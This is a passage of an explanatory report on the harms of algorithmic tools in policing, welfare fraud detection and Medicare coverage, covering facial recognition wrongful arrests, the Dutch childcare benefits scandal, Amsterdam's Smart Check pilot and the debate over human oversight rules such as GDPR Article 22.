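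Levy did not decide whether the match had tainted the line-up. The ACLU argued that it had in its *Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2024), and Levy found the argument compelling, but Woodruff's side had declined to adopt it. Michigan Public (2025) reported that Woodruff's lawyer planned to appeal.

### What Detroit agreed to change

Detroit police had made a similar mistake three years earlier. In January 2020 they arrested Robert Williams in front of his wife and two young daughters and held him for thirty hours. According to Open Casebook's *Settlement Agreement in Williams v. City of Detroit*, his was the first publicly reported wrongful arrest based on a false facial recognition match.

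The police were looking for a man who had stolen watches from a shop. A trained state examiner picked Williams out of hundreds of photos returned by the software. She later testified that she "loved" his facial hair growth pattern and the thickness of his lips. Williams's lawsuit, summarised in the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*, alleged that the detective left important facts out of his warrant request and that the city had no policy on facial recognition at the time.

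In June 2024 Detroit agreed to pay Williams $300,000, as White (2024), in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*, reported. It also accepted new rules, which the court can enforce for four years:

- Police can use facial recognition only on still images, and only to investigate violent crimes and the most serious home invasions.
- Two examiners and a supervisor must sign off on a lead.
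- Before a photo line-up, a supervisor must make sure that there is reliable evidence against the person besides the match.
- A match and a line-up identification together are not enough for an arrest or a warrant request.
- An officer who doesn't know which person is the suspect shows the witness the photos one at a time.
- Any warrant request must include a report on the search, which lists flaws in the probe image and gives the date of the matching photo.
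- The department must audit arrests and warrants that followed a match between February 2017 and August 2023, and tell prosecutors about any that lacked independent evidence.

The rules on independent evidence are the most important because they address the problem in the table above. They would have prevented Woodruff's line-up unless the police had found other evidence against her. Some of the other rules would help less. For example, the settlement bars police from using images from a facial recognition search in line-ups, but Woodruff's line-up already used a different photo from the one the search had found, and it showed the same lookalike. The first rule would have protected Williams, since shoplifting isn't on the list of crimes.

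### Fifteen of 23 departments

Rules like these help only if officers follow them. Reporters at The Washington Post used contracts, news reports and records requests to identify 75 police departments that use facial recognition. Forty of them shared records of cases in which it had led to arrests. Seventeen gave too little detail to show whether officers had tried to corroborate the match. Fifteen of the other 23, across 12 states, had arrested people without any independent evidence, in most cases against their own policies. One police report described an uncorroborated result as a "100% match".

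Each of the 15 departments had done this at least once, so the figure doesn't measure the share of arrests that lacked corroboration. Departments that keep and share detailed records may also differ from the rest. Some of the people arrested were probably guilty. Police in Florence, Kentucky, had made four such arrests. One person pleaded guilty to theft, and the other cases were still open when the Post published its findings.

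The Post counted eight people known to have been wrongfully arrested after a match. Courts or prosecutors eventually dismissed every case. Police could probably have ruled out most of them before the arrest with basic checks, such as confirming an alibi or comparing tattoos. New Jersey police arrested Nijeer Parks although DNA and fingerprints from the scene pointed to someone else.

### Sixteen months in jail in St Louis

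In January 2025 the Post was the first to report two of the cases, including that of Christopher Gatlin, a 29-year-old father of four. In December 2020 two men beat a security guard, Michael Feldman, on a train platform outside St Louis. Feldman suffered a brain injury and remembered almost nothing. After months without progress, the detective Matthew Shute ran a facial recognition search. The software's manual called for a high-quality image, but Shute used a blurry one of a man whose hood and surgical mask hid part of his face. Gatlin was one of several people the search returned. He was in the database because of earlier arrests, including one for a burglary charge that prosecutors had dropped.

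Eight months after the attack, officers showed Feldman six photos. He narrowed them down to two, put Gatlin's on the discard pile and said of the other man, "I want to say it's him." The officers didn't accept this straight away, and Feldman became unsure. One officer suggested he picture both men in a stocking cap. Feldman then picked Gatlin, and the officer said "Okay!" and had him sign the photo.

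This was the only evidence police had when they filed their complaint. They wrote that Gatlin "has been identified", without explaining how. He couldn't pay the $75,000 bond and spent 16 months in jail, partly because he cut off an ankle monitor while on conditional release.

Gatlin could not prove an alibi. He thinks he was at home with his family on the day of the attack, but nobody asked him about it until eight months later. Police can run a search at any time after a crime, so an innocent person may have to account for a day they have no reason to remember.

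A body-camera video of the line-up cleared Gatlin. A police report had mentioned the recording, but prosecutors said they learned of it only when an officer brought it up in a deposition, months after the arrest. A judge watched it in February 2024 and immediately ruled that the identification couldn't be used. Prosecutors dropped the charges in March, and Gatlin has sued. Gatlin's lawyer, Lima, asked Shute in court whether he believed this was a reliable way to identify a suspect, and Shute answered, "I do not." The county police told the Post that they train officers to corroborate matches and require supervisors to review cases where a match helps lead to an arrest, but they wouldn't discuss the investigation.

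In the other new case, Miami police held Jason Vernau for three days in July 2024 over a fraudulent $36,000 cheque. The software had correctly identified him as the man in the bank's video, but the bank had sent police the wrong clip, which showed Vernau cashing a legitimate $1,500 cheque on the same day. Checking the time of the transaction or his bank records would have cleared him. Miami police opened an internal investigation. A rule requiring officers to find other evidence before making an arrest would probably have prevented this one, but more accurate software would not have.

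### Lawsuits in 2026 and a ruling in Kentucky

By June 2026, the number of wrongful arrests linked to facial recognition had passed a dozen (CBS News, *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*). In September, a grandmother who had spent six months in jail sued for $10 million (The Korea Daily, *AI facial recognition*, 2026). Her complaint alleges that police in North Dakota treated a match as enough for an arrest, without corroborating evidence (McConvey, *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*, 2026). *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* (McConvey, 2026) describes the same failure in Florida.

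ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) describes the case of Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested in 2024 on suspicion of cheque fraud. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he wasn't at the bank when someone presented the cheque. In November 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss his lawsuit, writing that the constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI".

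The judge also found that the detective did not, at this stage, have qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages unless they violated a right that was already clearly established. In Woodruff's case, Judge Levy thought Oliver would probably have had immunity even if the match had made the warrant invalid, because nobody had pointed to an earlier ruling that would have made this clear to her. The Kentucky decision may make that defence harder for other officers to use. But it concerns an arrest that allegedly rested on a match alone, so it doesn't settle whether a match plus a line-up is enough. More officers may add a line-up after this ruling.

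### Why high test scores don't solve the problem

The best facial recognition software does very well in NIST's tests. *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (ID Tech, 2024) reported that an algorithm from the Japanese company NEC had a false negative identification rate of 0.15%, so it failed about once in 670 searches for people who were in the database. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a vendor, says it came first in the latest search of 12 million people's mug shots and made over 40% fewer errors on border photos than its 2025 entry.

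A low miss rate means the software usually finds culprits who are in the database, but it doesn't measure what happens when they aren't. In that case, an investigative search with no threshold would return a list of innocent people, even if the algorithm never missed anyone. Better software might make these mistakes harder to spot, because it would find closer lookalikes.

The photos in the tests are also much better than many that police use. NIST (2020) attributes the low error rates to mug shots that are mostly excellent and show cooperative people. Even with such photos, NIST (2019) found that for at least 5% of images, the right person often ranked first but with a score so low that a human had to tell true matches from false ones. Katie Kinsey of the Policing Project at New York University told the Post that nobody has independently tested the technology's accuracy as police typically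 use it, with poor images and an officer who picks from a list.

In 2019, federal tests found that some software misidentified Asian and Black people up to 100 times as often as it did white men. Singal (2026) reports in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* that differences between groups persist in newer tests that compare one photo with another. Products vary, and IDEMIA says its own is in the top tier for fairness. Seven of the eight people in the Post's count are Black. Biased software could be part of the reason, but the count is small and could also reflect whose photos are in mug-shot databases and which suspects police search for.

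### Crimes solved and searches nobody counts

Police argue that facial recognition is useful because it can provide a name when an investigation has no other leads. They credit it with helping to solve many difficult cases, including the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Federal investigators in that case also collected phone location data and social media posts, and obtained more than 1,200 convictions. Facial recognition can clearly be useful when investigators combine it with other evidence, although the number of convictions doesn't show how many people they would have found without the tool.

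Even a lead that is wrong half the time can be useful if officers check it quietly before they arrest anyone. Biometric Update's *Problem with police use of facial recognition isn't with the biometrics* blames police practice. This explanation is largely right for Vernau's arrest and partly right for the others. But a lookalike's photo is more persuasive than most bad tips, so officers need stricter rules for it than common sense would suggest. The prosecutor in Florence took the opposite view, telling the Post that officers had to be allowed to "use common sense and available methods".

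Good figures on crimes solved are as scarce as figures on errors. For an earlier investigation, the Post obtained records of facial recognition use in more than 1,000 criminal investigations over four years and found that authorities routinely failed to tell defendants about the software, according to Biometric Update's *Police use FRT in exactly the ways critics fear*. Clearview AI, one supplier, has told potential investors that 3,100 US police departments use its tools. Few departments keep records of their searches, and only seven states explicitly require police or prosecutors to disclose them.

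Nobody can calculate an error rate, because no one knows how many arrests have followed a match. A dozen wrongful arrests would be 1.2% of 1,000 such arrests, or 0.012% of 100,000. The dozen is also a minimum. Someone described in a case file only as having "been identified" may never learn that software was involved, and if an innocent person accepts a plea deal, the case would be recorded as solved.

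Detroit police now have to log their facial recognition searches and give a civilian board weekly counts of searches and leads, plus an annual count of the cases in which the technology helped. The rules don't specifically require them to count leads that pointed to the wrong person. A department could estimate that number by giving its analysts test images of people it has already identified, including some who aren't in the database, and counting how often the analysts name a match for someone who isn't there.

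## Fraud risk scores in Dutch benefits, and the law on human review

Welfare offices use risk scores to choose which claims to check, and they can withhold people's payments during the check. The Dutch government pays part of the cost of registered childcare for parents who work or study. The benefits office, then part of the tax authority, wrongly treated tens of thousands of these parents as fraudsters, and the scandal led the cabinet to resign in January 2021.

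Accounts differ on how much of this was due to an algorithm. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* says it played "a leading role". Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) calls the same algorithm a "small but important" aspect of the scandal. The evidence fits Amnesty's description better.

### How the model chose families

From April 2013 to November 2019, the benefits office ran its "risk classification model" every month to choose applications for manual review. The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, investigated the model and reported its findings in *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*. Benefits staff trained the model on examples of correct and incorrect applications. It compared each new application, or change to an existing one, with those examples on several dozen indicators, such as the distance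 between the family's home and the childcare centre. It scored each one from 0 to 1. In principle, staff reviewed every application that scored above 0.8, plus the highest-scoring of the rest.

The score estimated the risk that an application was incorrect, whether through fraud, such as a forged childcare contract, or through an honest mistake, such as misjudging next year's income. The office pays the benefit in advance and works out the final amount later, so a parent's honest mistake can grow into a large debt. According to the office's director, the model was meant to catch such mistakes early.

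One indicator was whether the applicant was Dutch. The director said that not being Dutch raised the score, although a high score required several indicators together. Nationality is partly relevant to eligibility, because parents from abroad must be living in the country legally, but the model had no indicator for legal residence. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens concluded that less intrusive data would have been enough, and that the office's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. The government accepted these conclusions, according to Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021).

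The office had dropped the indicator in October 2018, when retraining showed that it no longer helped to predict errors. But a government analysis in 2022 found that another indicator, "age-BSN", named after the Dutch citizen service number, also had a discriminatory effect. The people selected for review were often single, on low incomes and not Dutch.

### What the reviewers knew

Reviewers couldn't see which indicators had produced a high score. The tax authority told the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens that the employee handling a case did not know why the system had selected it, and Amnesty International reports the same.

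This made the reviewers a much weaker check on the model. Suppose a family has a high score mainly because its childcare centre is 60 kilometres from home. A reviewer who knows this can phone the mother and learn that she works next door to the centre. If the reviewer knows only that the score is high, they have to search the whole application for a problem, and may assume that there must be one. Allegheny County's child-protection workers could at least compare a doubtful score with the family's original records, whereas Dutch reviewers could check the application but not the reason it was under suspicion.

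Reviewers didn't accept every flag. *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (Dienst Toeslagen, 2024), the benefits office's own study, reports that the model selected almost 93,000 applications, about 26,000 for childcare benefit and the rest for rent benefit. Reviewers reduced or stopped the benefit in 60–70% of them.

That figure depends on how the office carried out its reviews as well as on the model's accuracy. The study examined 600 of the childcare cases, chosen to include every kind of result. In 448 of them the office had written to ask for information, and in 221 of those it got no reply or an incomplete one. It sent a reminder in only 71 of the 221 cases, although the law required one before it could stop the benefit. A parent who missed the letter could therefore lose money they were entitled to, and the records would show the flag as correct.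 If the office then trained the model on such cases, the model would have learned partly to find people who have trouble with official letters.

### From a letter to a debt

Being selected could affect a family's income immediately. Amnesty International says the office suspended payments to selected parents. Dienst Toeslagen says it delayed payment only on new applications, and that parents who had reported a change kept receiving their old amount until the review was over. But it also says some of its teams stopped the benefit when they sent the reminder letter, before the parent could answer.

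The office then demanded proof from parents, and often gave no answer when they asked which document was missing or what was wrong with the ones they had sent. It could take back everything it had paid and stop all future payments over very small errors, such as a missing signature on a childcare contract or a parent paying their own share of the costs late or not in full.

The table shows what this meant for two invented families, each with a childcare bill of €15,000 a year and each having failed to pay €200 of its own share. The percentages are the real rates for the lowest and highest incomes.

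| | Low income | High income |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the bill covered by the benefit | 96% | 33.3% |
| Benefit received | €14,400 | €5,000 |
| Repayment if the office recalculates the benefit for a bill €200 lower | €192 | €67 |
| Repayment if the office takes back everything | €14,400 | €5,000 |

The poorer family owes almost three times as much for the same mistake, because it had needed more help in the first place.

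A reviewer could also label a parent a fraudster, however minor the error. If such a parent had to repay more than €3,000, the office added a second label, "deliberate intent or gross negligence", without looking into what the parent intended. Parents with the second label couldn't repay in instalments. Of the 26,054 childcare applications the model selected, 3,085 (12%) ended with this label, compared with under 1% of the rent applications. Amnesty International describes families who lost their jobs or homes, and others whose marriages broke up under the stress.

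Few people contested the decisions. The selected applications, about 93,000 in all, led to 3,700 formal objections and 334 court appeals. In the sample of childcare cases, the office accepted 46 of the 67 objections or requests for revision. People with strong cases are more likely to object, so parents who didn't object would have succeeded less often, but many of them could probably have won.

### How much of the harm came from the model

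The best evidence on what the model contributed comes from the benefits office's study, which compared the 600 childcare cases selected using the model with 600 that the office had selected because the family received a large benefit. Some cases were included in the study because the parents were known victims of the scandal. Among the rest, the government later recognised 146 of 500 parents in the model's group as victims, and 145 of 500 in the large-benefit group.

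So a family that the model selected seems to have been in no more danger than one reviewed for another reason. After the review, however, staff marked 39% of the model's cases for a manual check of every later change, compared with 31% of the others, so a single flag could lead to years of checks.

The study has clear limits. The office was examining its own conduct, although two outside professors checked the method. It didn't assess whether any individual decision was right, and it had no figures on the "intent" label for the comparison group. It also lacked a suitable comparison for the rent cases. Most importantly, the office already regarded the people in both groups as risky. The study can't show what would have happened to these families without a review, and many would presumably have kept their benefit.

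The model therefore mainly determined which families went through a harsh process, and it was more likely to select people who weren't Dutch. It selected more than 80,000 people, and by January 2024 the government had recognised about 5,500 of them as victims. Journalists have counted nearly 35,000 wrongly accused parents, roughly six times as many, though the two figures use slightly different definitions.

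Many other families came under suspicion through manual fraud hunts. A gang had brought people from Bulgaria to the Netherlands to claim benefits in their names, and the outcry increased the political pressure to find organised fraud. A special team started work in 2013, often by investigating childcare agencies and their customers. Staff also searched their databases by nationality. After an alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, they investigated all 6,047 applicants with that nationality. They did this without machine learning, and the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found it discriminatory too. According to Amnesty International, the tax authority also had to recover enough money to cover the cost of its fraud detection, so it was rewarded for taking money back whether or not the accusation was true.

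The debts were large because, under a strict reading of the law, families had to repay everything even if they had made only a small error. The Council of State, the country's highest administrative court for benefit disputes, accepted that reading until October 2019, so parents who went to court couldn't count on getting a disproportionate debt reduced. Under such a rule, a more accurate model can do more harm. If reviewers check 1,000 families at random and find small errors in 300, then 300 families have to repay everything. If reviewers use a good model to choose the 1,000 families and find errors in 650, then 650 families have to repay everything.

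In December 2020 the government promised at least €30,000 to every parent it had wrongly accused. By June 2021, 42,000 parents had come forward and 19,000 had received a payment. In December 2024, Dienst Toeslagen, the benefits office, was still compensating parents, and the government had not yet decided whether to compensate people for the use of the model itself. The office was also piloting a new model for rent benefit. In May 2026 a commission urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling, citing the risk of discrimination, according to NL Times' *recipients of childcare benefits with dual nationality*.

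### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

While the national scandal was unfolding, the city of Amsterdam began building a fraud model that it hoped would be fair. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw, describes what happened to the model.

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker screens the application and can pass it to investigators, who may ask for bank records, summon the applicant or visit their home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. The city wanted a model called Smart Check to take over the screening, so that investigators would investigate fewer people but find errors in a larger share of cases. The city estimated that this would save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people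 out of debt collection.

Smart Check used 15 facts about an applicant, such as their assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and chose a type of model that lets staff see how each fact affects the score. It trained the model on 3,400 past investigations and set the threshold at 0.56.

Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives results for the algorithm's first version, which show that whether a model is fair depends on how fairness is measured.

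| | Dutch | Not Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 35% | 53% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 14% | 18% |
| Share wrongly flagged among those with nothing to investigate | 26% | 44% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 40% | 33% |

Three of the four measures suggest a bias against people who aren't Dutch, but Dutch people fare worse on the last one. As with the Wisconsin dropout scores, closing the gap on one measure will generally widen it on another. The city chose to equalise the measure in the second row because it wanted every group to carry the same burden of wrongful investigations.

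It also tested its caseworkers for bias, which few agencies do before they introduce a model. The caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag Dutch people and women, whereas Smart Check's first version was more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch people and men.

To correct the model, the data scientists changed how much each training example counted. They gave less weight to people with a non-Western nationality whose applications had deserved investigation and more to those whose applications hadn't. They did the reverse for people with a Western nationality. The gap in wrongful flags almost disappeared. The model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers in internal tests.

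### The pilot and its critics

In 2023 the city tried the model on nearly 1,600 real applications. It led to more investigations instead of fewer, and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications worth investigating. The bias had also reversed. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. In November 2023 the city official in charge, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the pilot.

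The training data helps explain the excess of flags. Over half of the training cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people on welfare. A model trained on so many problem cases tends to overestimate how common they are. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the threshold was too low and that the city could easily have raised it.

The new bias is harder to explain, and some of it may have been chance. If the city had scored 800 women and 800 men, and wrongly flagged 88 of the women and 72 of the men, it would have wrongly flagged 22% more women than men. But that is a difference of 16 people, which chance could easily produce. A longer pilot would have helped to show whether the bias was real. The project's manager, Paul de Koning, thought they needed another 12 months.

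It is also unclear how well the city could compare the model with its caseworkers. Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, but according to the Pulitzer Center account, a human reviewed the same applications. The Municipality of Amsterdam stated in its public register that an employee checked each label after the model assigned it. That check could explain why the two accounts differ, but it wasn't an independent comparison, because the employee had already seen the label.

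Some people involved in the project think the city was right to try. It looked for problems, found them and stopped before the model had affected many people. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that dropping the model meant returning to caseworkers, whom the city's tests had found to be biased. "It's a bit like no decision," he said. Amsterdam has promised a report on bias among its staff but has postponed it several times.

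Opponents had rejected the idea before anyone knew the results. The city consulted its Participation Council, a committee of 15 that includes welfare recipients and their advocates. The committee persuaded the city to use fewer variables and leave out age, but still wanted the experiment to end. It considered the model disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city put the cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for a consultancy. Elisabeth IJmker, a member of the elected city council, asked what else the money could have paid for, such as more staff to meet people in person.

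Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, thought that fixing the nationality bias could leave other biases in place, for instance against migrant women. He also asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but hadn't applied for it. This seems the most useful of the criticisms. Such a model would make mistakes too, but the people it wrongly flagged would spend a few minutes on an unnecessary letter instead of facing an investigation.

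Once the city had built the model, the pilot was still worth running, because good results on old data were a poor basis for a full launch. The decision that followed was weaker, because if bias was a good enough reason to stop the model, it was also a reason to address bias among the caseworkers.

### Universal Credit reviews in the UK

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions is testing a model that helps choose which claims to review in Universal Credit, the country's main benefit for people of working age. The department says staff will make all the decisions, but researchers have warned that the model could disadvantage some claimants, as reported in IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026).

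In October 2026 a member of parliament asked the department how many claims AI or machine learning models had referred for investigation since 2023, how many of those referrals it had upheld, and how the rates differed between protected groups. The department gave no figures and answered that it did not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation" (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026).

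The answer is consistent with the test, because a review checks whether a claim is accurate and isn't formally a fraud investigation. But the Dutch office made a similar distinction between errors and fraud, which did little to help the families. The word "directly" also doesn't rule out cases where a model selects a claim for review and the reviewer then refers it to investigators. Parliament still doesn't know how many of the people selected had done nothing wrong.

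The department has published more about an older model, which screens requests for advance payments of Universal Credit. According to Parallel Parliament's *Social Security Benefits*, it is about three times as good as a control group at identifying high-risk requests. It can still raise many false alarms. If, hypothetically, 4% of ordinary requests were high-risk, about 12% of flagged requests would be, and the other 88% would be false alarms.

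Reviews can be hard on people even if they end well. In Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman repeatedly forced through universal credit* (2026), a claimant describes the effect of repeated reviews by a department that knew about her history of suicidal thoughts. Nothing indicates that a model selected her, but her account shows why an evaluation of the new model should count the burden on the people it selects as well as the money it saves.

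### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

The Dutch and British authorities both stress that humans make the decisions. This matters legally because Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, that the person has explicitly agreed to, or that national law authorises with suitable safeguards. If the exception rests on a contract or consent, the person can still give their view, contest the result and ask for a human to step in.

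Because the law restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing, organisations may try to avoid it by adding a human who approves whatever the system produces. European regulators' guidance says this isn't enough, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a reviewer uses that authority.

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice extended Article 22 to some organisations that only supply a score. SCHUFA, a German company, calculates credit scores and passes them to lenders. After a lender refused someone a loan, that person asked SCHUFA how it had calculated their score. SCHUFA explained its method only in general terms, because it considered the details a trade secret, and argued that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws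 strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. The German court that referred the case had noted that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low.

Without this ruling, perhaps nobody would have had to explain the refusal. The lender could have said it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and SCHUFA could have said it hadn't decided anything.

The ruling's implications for fraud scores are less clear. Dutch reviewers left the benefit unchanged or increased it in 30–40% of the selected cases, so a high score didn't determine the result as a low credit score did. But the score largely determined who would face a review, and for new applicants a review delayed the first payment. A lawyer could argue that this delay is itself a significant effect for a family with little money. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens set out to examine, among other things, whether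 the benefits office had broken Article 22, but the three violations it reported all concern nationality.

### Article 14 and its postponement

Article 22 of the GDPR is about whether a human takes part in a decision. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the person overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output and override them. High-risk systems include those that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim essential benefits. A benefits office's model can be exempt if it only prepares cases for a human, but not if it profiles people.

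A rule like this would have addressed one clear fault in the Dutch system, where reviewers couldn't see what produced a score and so could hardly interpret it. But the rule doesn't apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

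### Green's objection to oversight rules

Ben Green and Yiling Chen found in experiments that people were poor at judging a risk tool's accuracy. Green thinks that rules on human oversight can do more harm than good, and examined 41 policies from around the world for *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Some restrict fully automated decisions, some emphasise that staff may depart from a tool's output, and some require "meaningful" human involvement.

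Green argues that all of them rely on people to do something that research suggests they do badly. People follow wrong advice, reject good advice and often can't tell which is which. If oversight doesn't work, a rule that requires it won't protect anyone, but it will make a flawed tool look acceptable. An agency can answer its critics by saying that a human always decides. When something goes wrong, the blame falls on an employee who had little control over the tool, instead of on the managers who bought it or the company that built it.

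The Dutch benefits office correctly notes in its 2024 study that the model never decided automatically whether anyone was entitled to a benefit, because staff always did that by hand. However, having staff make the decision did not help the families.

Green would put the burden on institutions instead. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for that decision at all and show evidence that the planned form of human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the plan.

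Defenders of oversight rules reply that people don't always do badly. Allegheny's child-protection workers were more likely to override the tool when its score was wrong, and the judge in Dane County imposed less unnecessary cash bail than the tool alone would have. Removing the human could therefore make some systems worse. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argue that people in these systems have roles besides catching errors, such as giving reasons, taking responsibility and treating the affected person with dignity. They agree that vague rules are a problem, but they want the law to specify the human's role and ensure that the person can fulfil it. In *Bias in the Loop*, Ugale (2026) makes a similar case about fraud examiners in US agencies. Ugale argues that examiners under pressure will predictably rely too much on a risk score, so agencies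 should design and audit the way people use the tool as well as its accuracy.

Both sides want evidence that a particular form of oversight works, so they disagree less than it seems. Green is right that requiring a human reviewer is not much of a safeguard by itself, since the Dutch system already had one. But the system was a poor test of oversight, as the defenders rightly say, because the reviewers didn't know why they were looking at a case. Better-informed reviewers might have closed many cases with a phone call.

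Even so, they could not have reduced the poorer family's debt from €14,400 to €192 while the office and the courts believed that the law required full repayment. How the law worked had to change, and a public debate before the model's launch might have raised this if it had covered what happens to people after they are flagged. Amsterdam's city council could not hold such a debate in time, because it learned of Smart Check only in March 2023, the month the pilot was due to start, after the city had been working on it for years.

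## Predicted recovery times and AI review in Medicare coverage

Former employees of naviHealth, a US company that manages nursing care for health insurers, say the company pushed them to make patients' outcomes match a model's predictions. Staff could see what the model predicted for each patient, whereas Dutch benefits reviewers couldn't see why a model had selected a family.

Medicare is the US government's health insurance for people who are 65 or older or have disabilities. In traditional Medicare, the government pays hospitals, doctors and nursing homes directly. In Medicare Advantage, the government pays a private insurer a fixed sum for each member, and the insurer must cover nearly all the same care. By 2023 more than 30 million people, over half of those eligible, had joined such a plan, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024).

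People who have had a stroke or broken a hip often go from the hospital to a nursing facility for a few weeks of therapy. Traditional Medicare typically covers up to 100 days there after a three-day hospital stay. Under traditional Medicare, nursing homes could earn more by keeping patients too long, and for decades some did. By contrast, an insurer that receives a fixed sum per member earns more if patients leave early.

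### A prediction of 17 days

naviHealth's algorithm, nH Predict, estimates how long a patient will stay in the facility. Ross and Herman (2023), in *Finalist*, a collection of their articles for the health news site STAT, describe a case manager using it for a man in his 80s with a broken shoulder, heart failure, kidney disease and diabetes. The case manager entered his diagnoses and answered questions such as how much trouble he had eating with a spoon. The software compared him with similar people in a database of 6 million past patients and estimated a stay of 17 days.

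The company has published no study of how accurate these estimates are. Even an accurate estimate would be a poor limit on coverage, because patients with similar records recover at different speeds. Suppose 17 days is the median for patients like this man, so half need 17 days or less and half need longer. The table shows 100 invented patients.

| Care needed | Patients | Average need (days) | Average days lost if payment ends after day 17 |
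|---|---|---|---|
| 17 days or fewer | 50 | 12 | 0 |
| 18 to 24 days | 25 | 21 | 4 |
| 25 days or more | 25 | 37 | 20 |

Ending payment after day 17 cuts short the care of all 50 patients who need longer. They lose 600 days in total, 500 of them among the quarter who recover most slowly. If the prediction were a mean instead of a median, somewhat fewer than half would need longer, because a few very long stays raise the mean.

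The length of past stays is also a poor measure of need. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician who studies bias in algorithms, told STAT that people leave nursing homes early because they have bad insurance or can't pay, and that the algorithm learns from those stays too. If naviHealth adds its own cases to the database, a stay that ended because payment stopped on day 17 will look like a 17-day recovery. The company hasn't disclosed enough about its data for outsiders to tell whether this happens.

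In 2019 the algorithm predicted that Frances Walter, an 85-year-old in Wisconsin with a shattered shoulder, would be ready to leave in 16.6 days. Her insurer, naviHealth client Security Health Plan, stopped paying on the 17th day. Medical notes showed she couldn't dress herself or go to the bathroom without help. More than a year later, a judge called the decision "at best, speculative" and found that the insurer owed her for over three weeks of care.

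### Targets of 3% and then 1%

UnitedHealth, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, bought naviHealth in 2020. Internal documents that STAT obtained show that in 2022 naviHealth set case managers a target of keeping stays within 3% of the days the algorithm predicted. In 2023 it narrowed the target to less than 1%. The target applied to the combined stays of a manager's patients. If the algorithm predicted a total of 100 days for ten patients, the manager was expected to keep their combined stays under 101 days.

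A target for total days is less harsh than a limit on each patient, because patients who leave early offset those who need longer. In the example above, however, the predictions add up to 1,700 days and the patients need 2,050, so a manager could meet the 1% target only by cutting 333 days of needed care.

If the predictions were accurate mean stays, the total would be about right on average. But a manager with 27 patients, like the one STAT observed, would still miss the target almost half the time by chance, even if every patient stayed exactly as long as they needed. The 2023 target also counted the short stays of patients who soon went back to hospital, so a patient who got worse could help a manager meet it.

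Former case managers said that missing the target put them at risk of discipline. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said naviHealth fired her in 2023 for missing performance goals, including this one, and for late paperwork. The company's physicians issue the denials, but case managers assemble the records and decide whether to ask for more time. The case managers STAT interviewed said the physicians refused most of these requests. In 2021 staff complained that naviHealth had stopped paying for patients who still needed intravenous antibiotics. A supervisor told them that one physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing".

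Several former employees thought the algorithm was useful and objected only to how the company applied it. They said that before the takeover it had been a guide to what a patient might need, and that a policy change then turned its estimate into a limit.

UnitedHealth said that naviHealth neither used the tool to deny care nor encouraged employees to do so, and that medical directors make the decisions using Medicare's criteria. naviHealth said that the 1% target was one of several measures and didn't apply to any individual patient's care. Its spokesperson said in KFF Health News' *Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care* that predicted stays "are estimates only".

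A physician may well have signed every denial, as UnitedHealth says, but the tool could still have influenced the result. It set the date a case came up for review, and the target gave case managers a reason not to ask for more time. It is much less clear how often this changed a decision. STAT's evidence on that comes from internal messages, a few former employees, and families whose cases reporters chose to describe.

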